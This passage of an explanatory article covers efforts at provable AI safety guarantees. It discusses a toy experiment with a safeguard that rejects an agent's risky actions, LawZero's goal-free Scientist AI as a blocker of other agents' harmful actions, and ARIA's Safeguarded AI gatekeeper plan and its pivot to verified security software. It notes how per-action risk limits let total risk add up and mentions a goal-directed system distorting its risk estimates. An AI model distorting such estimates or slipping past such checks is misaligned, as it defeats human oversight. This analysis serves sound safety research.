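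With α close to zero, the safeguard prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a safeguard that averaged over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

A 95% guarantee in this game requires α below about 1 in 20,000, which is at the cautious end of the range. The theorem is sound, but a strong guarantee may leave the agent almost unable to act, even in a game with only 1,024 possible worlds. It's hard to see how a useful version would work in the real world unless someone finds a way to rule out far-fetched theories without ruling out the true one.

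A limit on the risk of each action still lets the total risk add up, as separate limits for each AI model do. A safeguard that used the true theory and allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion still let many explosions happen. An agent that took a 10% risk on all 25 turns would have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation, to pursue this approach. Its main project, Scientist AI, aims to build a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. The system could estimate the chance that another AI agent's action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. Without goals, it would be less likely to distort its estimates. But the estimates would come from a trained network, so a developer would still have to show how far they could be wrong before calling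 the result a guarantee.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 proposal, designed it. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes that the programme also set out to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks what the AI does.

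ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In November 2025, it cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that recent frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the project was supposed to develop. ARIA moved the money to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

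ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme then dropped a planned second round of applications in areas such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity. According to its page from mid-2026, the programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. Rapid progress had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

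Ammann's plan also gives a political reason. International agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient to AI. This is a major retreat for anyone who hoped the programme would make proof a condition of releasing frontier models, but it is reasonable, because a gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a model released without one.

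The programme has produced foundational work and early trials. Its researchers have worked on mathematical languages for describing world models and specifications. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of these projects as closed and others as active, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is working with companies on possible uses. ARIA doesn't report a frontier AI system operating under the kind of guarantee that the original plan described.

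According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA was still accepting proposals in December 2026 for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Funded teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system. Combining proofs with attacks makes sense because the proof covers every attack within the stated assumptions, and the attackers can look for ways around those assumptions. An earlier American military programme gives some reason for optimism, since its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carries people.

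The programme is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control depend on. It could protect a power grid from an attacker using any AI model, even if the model's developer had been reckless. But it wouldn't stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.
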